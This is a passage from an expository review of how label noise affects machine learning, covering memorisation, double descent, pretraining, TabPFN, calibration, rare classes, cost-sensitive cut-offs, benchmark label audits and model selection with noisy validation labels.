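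Stopping training early may also prevent a network from learning rare cases. Three correctly labelled patients with an unusual form of pneumonia influence training about as much as three mislabelled patients who resemble each other, so a network that stops training before it learns the mistakes may also miss the rare form. In Arpit and colleagues' experiments, dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most effective of the methods they tried at slowing the memorisation of random labels without lowering accuracy on real data. However, they measured overall accuracy, which would barely change if the network got a few rare cases wrong.

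### Many wrong labels for each correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that networks can learn even when nearly all the labels are random. They kept every correctly labelled example and, for each one, added α examples with random labels, which could be correct by chance. The table shows the highest noise level they tried on each data set.

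| Data set | Random labels per clean one | Share of labels that are right | Share for each wrong class | Accuracy on clean test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (top five guesses) |

In the noisy MNIST training data, the correct label was only one percentage point more common than each incorrect label. Larger networks tolerated this noise better, while the accuracy of a network with no hidden layer fell to about 40%.

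The number of clean examples in this experiment stayed the same while the training set grew, so at α = 100 the 60,000 MNIST images would become about six million examples. In most applications, a wrong label replaces a correct one, so the result does not mean that 89% of the labels in an ordinary data set could be wrong without much harm. When Szczecina and colleagues flipped 80% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels without adding data, a network trained from scratch reached only 27% accuracy. Accuracy was 85% in Rolnick and colleagues' test at about the same noise rate, though the networks and training times also differed.

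When a training set has α randomly labeled examples for every clean one, the theory of symmetric noise predicts that the gaps in error rate between good and bad classifiers shrink by a factor of 1 + α. A learner therefore needs about (1 + α)² times as many examples in total. Since only one in 1 + α of these is guaranteed to be clean, the number of clean examples must grow in proportion to 1 + α. Raising α from 10 to 50 should then require about 4.6 times as many clean examples. Rolnick and colleagues found a fivefold increase on MNIST, where reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean examples at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50.

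One possible explanation for neural networks' tolerance of label noise is that random labels within a batch push the weights in different directions, so their effects mostly cancel out. In experiments, larger batches helped, as did smaller training steps when noise was high. With a simulated infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as noise increased.

The noisy examples were copies of the clean images, which could have made the task easier because the same picture appeared many times and its correct label was slightly more common than any other. The researchers checked this by using different images for the noisy examples on a subset of MNIST with 2,500 clean labels, and the results were almost identical.

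Rolnick and colleagues also tested less symmetric errors on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Accuracy stayed close to the level for symmetric noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. Making the errors favour confusable digits made little difference. Khan and Misri found that confusable errors had a much larger effect, but they used 2,818 training examples, whereas Rolnick and colleagues had many thousands of clean ones. Rolnick and colleagues did not test errors that depend on the individual image, and they exclude errors chosen by an adversary.

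Images from outside the classes did less damage. Adding randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images to CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did, and adding pure static did not lower it. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that mislabelled images from web searches, many of which show none of the classes, do less harm than images with flipped labels.

### Why error can peak when a model just fits the data

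When data is noisy, a larger neural network may be better than a smaller one, although the usual advice is to choose a smaller model because it cannot memorise as much. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks of many sizes for up to 4,000 epochs. As network size increased, test error first fell, then rose to a peak near the size at which the networks could just match all the training labels, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent.

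Linear regression has a similar peak, and there the mathematics is simple. Suppose there are n examples and p independent features that follow bell curves with equal variance. When p exceeds n, many sets of weights match the labels exactly. Gradient descent from a starting point of zero finds the smallest set, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues suggest may help explain why networks generalise. The average error that label noise adds to predictions, as a multiple of the noise variance, is

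p / (n − p − 1) if p < n − 1, and n / (p − n − 1) if p > n + 1

| Features, with 100 examples | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With 100 features and 100 examples, only one set of weights matches every label, and matching a wrong label may require very large weights that distort predictions everywhere. With 1,000 features, small changes to many weights are enough to match the wrong label. The table does not include a separate error that arises when a model has more features than examples, which is that it also underestimates the true pattern. For labels of +1 and −1, the noise variance is 4η(1 − η), so the peak is higher at η = 0.2 than at η = 0.1.

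Nakkiran and colleagues think something similar happens in neural networks, though they call the full mechanism an open question. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, test error levelled off around the critical size without a clear peak. With 10% and 20% label noise, test error peaked, and the peak moved towards larger networks because wrong labels take more capacity to fit. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found the same shift. Some networks also had a peak on clean CIFAR-100 data, so a peak does not require wrong labels. Nakkiran and colleagues see noise as one way to make the data hard for the model to fit.

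The same thing can happen during training. In a large network with noisy labels, test error fell, rose as the network began to match the training data, and fell again with further training. In one case with 10% noise, the final error was below the first minimum, so stopping at the first peak in accuracy would have left the error higher. In medium-sized networks, test error did not fall a second time, and stopping early gave the best results. Small networks kept improving as training continued.

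More data can also fail to help. Memorising a larger training set requires a larger network, so adding data can move a network that was more than large enough into the critical range. For some networks trained to the end on CIFAR-10, four times as much data brought no improvement.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent to about three decades before its rediscovery in 2019 and notes that it also occurs in random forests. Double descent may matter little in practice. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the peak in test error generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because of early stopping. A network with noisy labels is most at risk of this peak if it can only just fit its training data and trains without early stopping.

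### Which part of a network the noise damages

In the master's thesis *K-Inverse-RFM*, Pasternak (2025) compared neural networks with recursive feature machines, which learn features without layers. A recursive feature machine predicts with kernel regression, a weighted sum over the training examples in which similar examples count more. It then measures how strongly its predictions respond to each input, gives the influential inputs more weight in judging similarity, and repeats the process.

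Given two numbers from 0 to 60, the model had to predict the remainder when their sum or product is divided by 61, so 40 + 30 gives 9. Half of the possible pairs formed the training set. Earlier work had found that both neural networks and recursive feature machines solve such tasks perfectly with clean labels. Pasternak made 2% to 32% of the training labels wrong. The networks stayed above 80% accuracy on the test pairs, while the recursive feature machines declined steeply and ended 68 percentage points behind.

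To find the cause, Pasternak used the outputs of a trained network's first layer as features for kernel regression. With features from a network trained at 16% noise, kernel regression was almost perfect at every noise level and outperformed the network itself. With features from a network trained at 32% noise, it did less well but still far better than the recursive feature machine. Kernel regression can therefore work well despite wrong labels if it has good features, and the recursive feature machine's main weakness is in learning those features.

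The near-perfect result at 32% noise is partly an artefact, because the features came from a network trained on cleaner labels. A second experiment avoids this by using 32% noise throughout. Kernel regression on first-layer features was again more accurate than the whole network, by up to 30 percentage points. As training continued, the network's accuracy declined, but its first-layer features kept improving. Pasternak suggests that most of the overfitting happens in the last layer, which turns features into predictions.

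On average, a modified recursive feature machine closed 64% of the accuracy gap to the networks, and it was about as accurate as they were at noise levels up to 14%. For that comparison, Pasternak reports the highest test accuracy each model reached, so the results don't show any later decline from overfitting. The tests covered only small feedforward networks on mathematical problems with exact answers, so the results may not apply to images or medical records.

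### Whether pretraining reduces the loss

If label noise harms a network's features less than its final layer, learning the features without the noisy labels should help. Szczecina and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Some of their networks started from random weights and others from weights trained on ImageNet. A third group first trained on the CIFAR-10 images without labels, by learning to recognise altered versions of the same picture (SimCLR). All then trained for ten epochs on labels with symmetric noise. The table shows test accuracy, with the change from training on clean labels in brackets.

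| Noise rate | Random start | ImageNet start | Pretrained on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% (−2.9) | 87.3% (−2.2) | 86.5% (−2.2) |
| 40% | 73.0% (−10.3) | 81.9% (−7.6) | 82.8% (−5.9) |
| 60% | 59.5% (−23.8) | 74.0% (−15.4) | 77.5% (−11.1) |
| 80% | 27.3% (−56.0) | 33.7% (−55.8) | 57.2% (−31.5) |

Pretraining on the same images nearly halved the loss at 40% noise and more than halved it at 60%. The paper concludes that ImageNet weights offer little or no advantage as noise increases, but its results support this only at 80% noise. At 60% noise, networks initialized with ImageNet weights were still 14.5 points more accurate than those initialized with random weights.

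Pretraining helped much less with human errors than with synthetic ones. On CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric noise lowered accuracy by 14.8 points without pretraining and 9.0 with it. Human labels with about the same noise rate lowered it by 12.3 points without pretraining and 11.8 with it. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers pretrained for 50 epochs before training on the human labels and 100 before training on the synthetic ones, although they found that most of the benefit came within 50. Pretraining gives similar images similar features, which helps when errors are random but probably can't help much when people make the same mistake about similar images.

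Pretrained language models follow the same order of learning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which Tänzer and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on noisy labels to find names in text. They distinguished a fitting phase, a settling phase and a phase in which the model memorised the wrong labels. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that training only a small number of added weights is generally more robust than retraining the whole model at noise rates of 20% to 60%. They attribute this to the few added weights leaving less room to memorise errors.

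### Models pretrained on artificial tables

TabPFN's weights do not change when it receives a new table, so it cannot gradually memorise the labels as an ordinary network does. Its developers trained it on about 130 million artificial data sets, and in each one it had to predict held-out labels from the labelled examples. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* suggests that this training makes TabPFN less likely to rely on chance patterns in a particular table, because they would not help with the next one. The paper presents this as a hypothesis that only further pretraining experiments could settle.

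That paper's evidence is based on AUC, which symmetric noise affects less than it affects accuracy. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, ran a stricter test that counted wrong predictions on two artificial problems with five features and symmetric noise of 10% to 40%. With 30% noise and at least 5,000 training examples, TabPFN came close to the Bayes classifier on both problems. At 40% noise, it did much worse on small training sets. The theory of symmetric noise predicts this, since the number of examples needed roughly quadruples from 30% to 40% noise.

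One problem had two bell-shaped classes, with 90% of the examples in the larger one. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell curve to each class, is ideal for such data when the labels are clean. At 30% label noise, each recorded class is a mixture of both curves, and the method's error would rise from 3.4% to 4.4% even with unlimited data. TabPFN doesn't depend on one fixed shape for the classes, and it also did better than nearest neighbours in most settings.

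If a new problem differs from the artificial data sets used to pretrain TabPFN, its errors may persist no matter how much data it receives. Zhang, Tan and colleagues found such a case in a regression problem where all 100 features mattered equally. Their study used the second version of TabPFN, and its developers have since released newer ones. The pretraining data are not public, so nobody outside the company can check which kinds of label error they included.

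Most of the evidence on feature noise comes from tests with irrelevant columns. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, TabPFN's AUC stayed high as the number of features rose from 4 to 512, although only two were informative. The paper tested no other models. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 data sets. Adding noise columns lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.845 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.821. TabPFN still scored higher, but its drop was no smaller than XGBoost's. Extra columns leave the informative values intact, so neither result shows whether pretraining helps when those values are wrong.

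## Probabilities, rare classes and test sets under noise

Accuracy measures only how often a classifier picks the right class. A doctor deciding whether to order a risky test also needs to know how probable the illness is, and label noise can make the classifier's estimate of that probability badly wrong while accuracy stays the same.

### Right predictions with wrong probabilities

Suppose a patient's measurements give a 95% probability of pneumonia. Symmetric noise at η = 0.2 lowers the share of such patients labeled with pneumonia to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 77%, and a learner with enough data estimates a probability of 77%. It still predicts pneumonia, but the doctor sees a 23% chance that the patient doesn't have it when the true chance is 5%.

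A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that 77% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 77% really are ill. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test examples into bins by predicted probability and compute

ECE = Σ (share of examples in the bin) × |share that are positive − average predicted probability|

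If every patient in the test set were like the one above, the ECE would be 0.95 − 0.77 = 0.18. With more than two classes, researchers usually compare accuracy with confidence, the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, which lowers the ECE. A low ECE also doesn't make a classifier useful. If half of all patients are ill, giving everyone a probability of 50% has an ECE of zero but doesn't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

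Khan and Misri measured the calibration of Laya, the network that sorts messages. The table lists the network's confidence alongside its accuracy on clean test labels.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 93.5% | 7.0% |
| 10% symmetric | 86.7% | 82.1% | 6.4% |
| 20% symmetric | 83.5% | 71.2% | 13.1% |
| 40% symmetric | 78.1% | 53.8% | 24.4% |
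| 20% confusable-pair | 79.4% | 72.2% | 8.9% |

With 10% symmetric noise, accuracy hardly changed but confidence fell by 11 points. The ECE doesn't show this drop because the network went from overconfident to underconfident by a similar amount. Some of the drop may come from the adjustment that Laya's training program makes to the probabilities at the end, because the held-out examples it uses had the same share of wrong labels.

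### Recalibrating with noisy labels

The standard way to fix bad calibration is to adjust a trained classifier's probabilities using held-out examples. For instance, isotonic regression replaces each score with the share of positive labels among examples with similar scores, and never assigns a lower probability to a higher score. If the held-out labels contain the same noise, even a perfect adjustment to them gives a probability of 77% when the true probability is 95%.

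In *LWCal*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested such adjustments on random forests for nine two-class problems. They corrupted the training and calibration labels but kept the test labels clean. Half the tests used symmetric noise, and the other half flipped positives more often than negatives. Their own method, LWCal, is a version of isotonic regression that gives less weight to calibration examples whose labels contradict the forest's predictions. The table shows the average ECE.

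| Noise level | No adjustment | Isotonic regression | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 |
| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 |

Averaged over all noise levels, isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.147 with noisy calibration labels and 0.057 with clean ones. Between 30% and 40% noise, the unadjusted forest's ECE improved, but its log loss rose from 0.479 to 0.594. This happened because ECE doesn't measure how informative the probabilities are, while log loss penalises vague probabilities as well as wrong ones.

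LWCal worked well under symmetric noise, but when positives were flipped more often than negatives, it was no better than isotonic regression (0.146 against 0.144). LWCal probably also depends on the true classes being easy to separate. If 30% of similar patients really are healthy, their correct labels differ from the forest's predictions just as wrong labels would, and ignoring them makes the classifier overconfident. On an artificial data set with many weak features, LWCal raised the ECE from 0.146 to 0.166.

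Noisy test labels can hide the whole problem. If a classifier gives a group of patients a probability of 77% and the noisy records also list 77% of them as ill, its measured ECE is zero. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) observes that uniform noise distorts only the accuracy in each bin and leaves the confidence alone. Anyone who knows the noise rate can therefore correct the measurement. With two classes,

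true accuracy in the bin = (measured accuracy − η) / (1 − 2η)

which gives (0.77 − 0.2)/0.6 = 95% here. This requires only the average noise rate in each bin, so nobody has to find out which labels are wrong.

### Why rare classes fill up with errors

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease and clerks flip a random 5% of the labels. About 48 of the 950 healthy patients become false positives, while only two or three of the ill patients lose their label. The records then list about 95 people as ill, and half of them are healthy. In general, if a share π of the examples is truly positive,

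share of positive labels that are wrong = η(1 − π) / (η(1 − π) + (1 − η)π)

When 5% of the labels in each class are flipped (η = 5%), the share of patients labelled ill who are actually healthy is 5% if the classes are equally common, 32% if one patient in ten is ill, and 84% if one in a hundred is.

The accuracy of positive labels depends heavily on the direction of the errors. If clerks labeled 5% of ill patients as healthy but made no other errors, every positive label would be correct. To keep 95% of the positive labels correct, they can mislabel at most about 0.3% of healthy patients as ill.

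With enough data, a classifier can still learn to recognize the disease if the real cases resemble each other and the false ones are scattered among the healthy. But any method that describes each class by its average is now using an "ill" class in which half the people are healthy. With the fever rates from the naive Bayes example, a fever would multiply the odds of illness by 4.4 instead of 8.

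The same errors in a test set make a perfect classifier look poor. Classifiers for rare classes are often judged by precision, the share of predicted cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds. A classifier that identifies exactly the 50 ill patients would have a measured precision of 95% but a measured recall of only 50%, because half of the people recorded as ill are healthy.

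Rechecking only the 95 patients recorded as ill, less than a tenth of the total, would correct about 95% of the wrong labels. It would miss the two or three ill patients among the 905 recorded as healthy.

Theory for this setting is recent. Diochnos describes work that guarantees high precision and recall under random label noise, including an algorithm for classes of unequal size.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

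Missing a serious illness is usually worse than raising a false alarm. A cost-sensitive classifier takes this into account by predicting illness whenever its probability exceeds

cut-off = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the cut-off is 50%, and symmetric noise leaves the decisions unchanged. Any other cut-off moves. At η = 5%, a true probability p becomes 0.9p + 0.05 in the records, so a classifier that uses the recorded probability makes these decisions:

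| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Intended cut-off | Actual cut-off in true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 19 | 5% | 0% |

In the last row, nobody's recorded probability is below 5%, so the classifier raises the alarm for practically everyone. More data would not help. If the noise rate is known, moving the cut-off on the recorded probability to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 9.5% solves the problem.

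Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Study of the Noise Impact on Cost-Sensitive Learning*, compared the effects of wrong training labels on accuracy and on the total cost of mistakes. They found that label noise harms cost-sensitive learning more than ordinary learning, especially when misclassifying some classes is extremely expensive. The shifting cut-off would explain this, though limited data and the choice of learner probably contribute too.

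One response is to clean the classes that are expensive to misclassify more thoroughly. *Class noise handling for effective cost-sensitive learning by cost-guided iterative classification filtering* (2006) uses a filter that concentrates on these classes, and reports a significant reduction in misclassification costs on noisy data. When an expensive class is also rare, such a filter may discard real cases, as Brodley and Friedl's majority filter did with nearly all the days of severe fire.

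Another common practice for rare classes is to weight the examples so that both classes count equally, which is safe under symmetric noise. This is equivalent to using the recorded share of positives as the cut-off. In the example with 1,000 patients, that cut-off is 9.5%, and a recorded probability of 9.5% corresponds to a true probability of 5%, the true share of positives. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, study the broader problem of designing algorithms that, given enough data, do as well as possible on a range of such measures when error rates differ between two classes.

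### Random errors in test labels

Outside experiments, test labels usually contain errors too.

If a random 10% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong, a perfect classifier would score 90%. By the formula for disagreement with noisy labels, two classifiers with true accuracies of 95% and 94% would score 86.0% and 85.2%. The better one still scores higher on average, but the gap has shrunk from 1 point to 0.8, so detecting it reliably takes about 1.6 times as many test examples.

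If a classifier scores well above 90% on a large test set in which 10% of the labels are wrong, it must be reproducing many of the errors, so they can't be random.

### How shared errors reward the worse model

When training and test labels contain the same errors, a classifier can learn to reproduce them. Suppose 5% of patients have an unusual form of pneumonia that doctors at one hospital always record as "no pneumonia". Classifier A learns to label these patients the same way and diagnoses everyone else correctly. Classifier B diagnoses the unusual form correctly but misdiagnoses 2% of the other patients.

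| | True accuracy | Score on the hospital's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95.0% | 100% |
| Classifier B | 98.1% | 93.1% |

The hospital would choose A, and a larger test set would only make it more confident in that choice. Random test errors make a classifier look worse than it is, but shared errors can make it look better. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) also mentions the danger of shared errors.

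### The 2021 audit of ten benchmarks

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. They used Confident Learning to flag suspicious labels, then had five online workers review each flagged example, or each example in a sample of them for the largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard, giving an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets. The rates ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST to 10% for the sketches in QuickDraw, with about 6% for ImageNet.

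These figures are lower limits, because workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of them, which would raise the total to nearly 20%. But in 9% of the unflagged images, both the recorded label and an alternative fitted, and only 3% had a clearly better label.

Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it did change their ranking on the 1,428 images that had a wrong label and a clear correct one. On these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning systematic labelling errors. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if such mislabelled images made up 9% of the test set instead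 of 2.9%.

The reversal shows that good scores on wrong labels can contribute to a model's lead, but it doesn't establish that small networks are generally safer. No prediction can match both the wrong label and the right one, so models that match more of the wrong labels have fewer chances to match the right ones. The selection of images may also have favoured certain models. Confident Learning used a ResNet-50 to find the ImageNet errors, and an image entered this group only if workers preferred the alternative label that the method proposed. That should help ResNet-50 and similar networks, and ResNet-50 did come second on the corrected labels.

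### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Confident Learning works poorly when the errors are systematic, because a model trained on them learns to reproduce them. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, therefore had seven volunteers check all 400,000 labels of a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into 16 types, such as letters, memos and invoices. The volunteers took about two years and found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Of the letters that the researchers moved to another class, 84% were memos.

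The best reported accuracy on this benchmark is 98.8%, but about 3.8% of the documents clearly belong in a different class from the recorded one. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels, a classifier can reach that accuracy only by reproducing more than two thirds of them. Duplicates make this easier, since 35% of the test documents have a near-copy in the training set.

Classifiers can learn to give every page of one kind its most common label. Some scans contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including the 11 with other labels.

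The 10.5% depends partly on the auditors' own rules, because the benchmark did not define its classes. For example, they assigned bank cheques to "budget" instead of "invoice" because cheques were more common in "budget". After they corrected the labels and fixed other defects, including the duplicates, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher.

Audits that apply different standards can report very different error rates. *SALUS* (2026) cites two audits of BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. One found errors in 6.9% of its sample and the other in 50.1% of the development set. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) checked 1,047 test answers in a benchmark of medical calculations using AI agents, which flagged 26.6% as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the agents in all seven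 cases they reviewed at that stage, but seven cases are too few to confirm the overall rate.

Benchmarks for language models also inherit errors from one another. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. They flagged a question if stronger models matched its official answer less often than weaker ones did, a method that can't find mistakes the strongest models share. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong official answer, according to a language model that weighed the verdicts of several strong models. Some of the wrong answers had been copied from older data sets, and others came from mechanical rules, such as marking an answer as better because it met a formatting requirement.

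Land and Bikel also found a likely case of shared errors in a reward model, which is a model that scores the answers of other language models. On questions with wrong official answers, it chose the official answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It had trained on 40 million comparisons from public sources, which may have included the benchmark questions. Its developers may also have tuned it to do well on these benchmarks. Its answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

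### Choosing models and settings with noisy labels

Developers use a validation set, data kept out of training, to choose between models and pick settings such as the depth of a tree. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that noisy validation labels can identify the best classifier under class-conditional noise. The proof assumes that the correct label remains the most common in each class and that a perfect classifier exists among the candidates. Without a perfect candidate, developers have only Toner and Storkey's guarantee, which covers only symmetric noise.

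Chen and colleagues also calculate that with 1,000 noisy validation examples, there is a 99% probability that a classifier's measured accuracy is at most 4.8 points too high. They consider this precise enough for choosing models. But with two classes and η = 0.2, a 4.8-point error on noisy labels corresponds to 8 points of true accuracy, and competing settings often differ by much less. Comparing the candidates on the same examples is more precise than this bound suggests, because much of the chance variation affects all of them equally.

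In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) give an example in which validation led to the wrong choice of model. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 images with 40% instance-dependent noise in both the training and validation labels.

| Network | Accuracy on noisy validation labels | Accuracy on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
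| Pretrained on images without labels | 46.5% | 65.8% |
| Co-Teaching | 45.9% | 69.9% |

The 0.6-point difference on the noisy labels could be due to chance. But under symmetric noise at this rate, Co-Teaching would have been about 2.3 points ahead, so the pattern of errors probably favoured the pretrained network.

Noisy validation labels also affect the choice of settings. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), researchers flipped labels at random and used cross-validation to choose the number of trees in a boosted model. The more labels they flipped, the fewer trees cross-validation selected. This is sensible when the training data is noisy, because additional trees would mostly fit the errors. Clean validation labels are still better when available. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) compared several training methods, and most reached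 higher test accuracy when clean labels were used to choose the settings and the stopping point.

Published comparisons of methods for noisy labels can therefore be too optimistic if they rely on clean validation data that users won't have. In *crowd-hpo* (2025), Herde, Lührs and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of learning from online workers' labels and found none that systematically tuned settings on noisy validation data. Tuning can change which method looks best. On one set of news articles, the method that ranked first with default settings fell to fifth after tuning on clean labels, and the ninth rose to first. In their tests of 13 methods on 35 data sets, selection rules that used only the workers' labels still found good settings. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports both a network's best test accuracy and its accuracy at the epoch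 that noisy validation labels would select, so readers can see the difference.

Developers who can recheck only some labels can start with the most suspicious ones. Bernhardt and colleagues ranked images by how strongly a network's prediction contradicted the label, and put ambiguous images later because they need more opinions. In simulations, this method needed a third to two fifths as many new annotations as random checking to make 90% of the labels correct. A validation set still needs some random checks, because a network that has learned a systematic error will not flag labels with that error.
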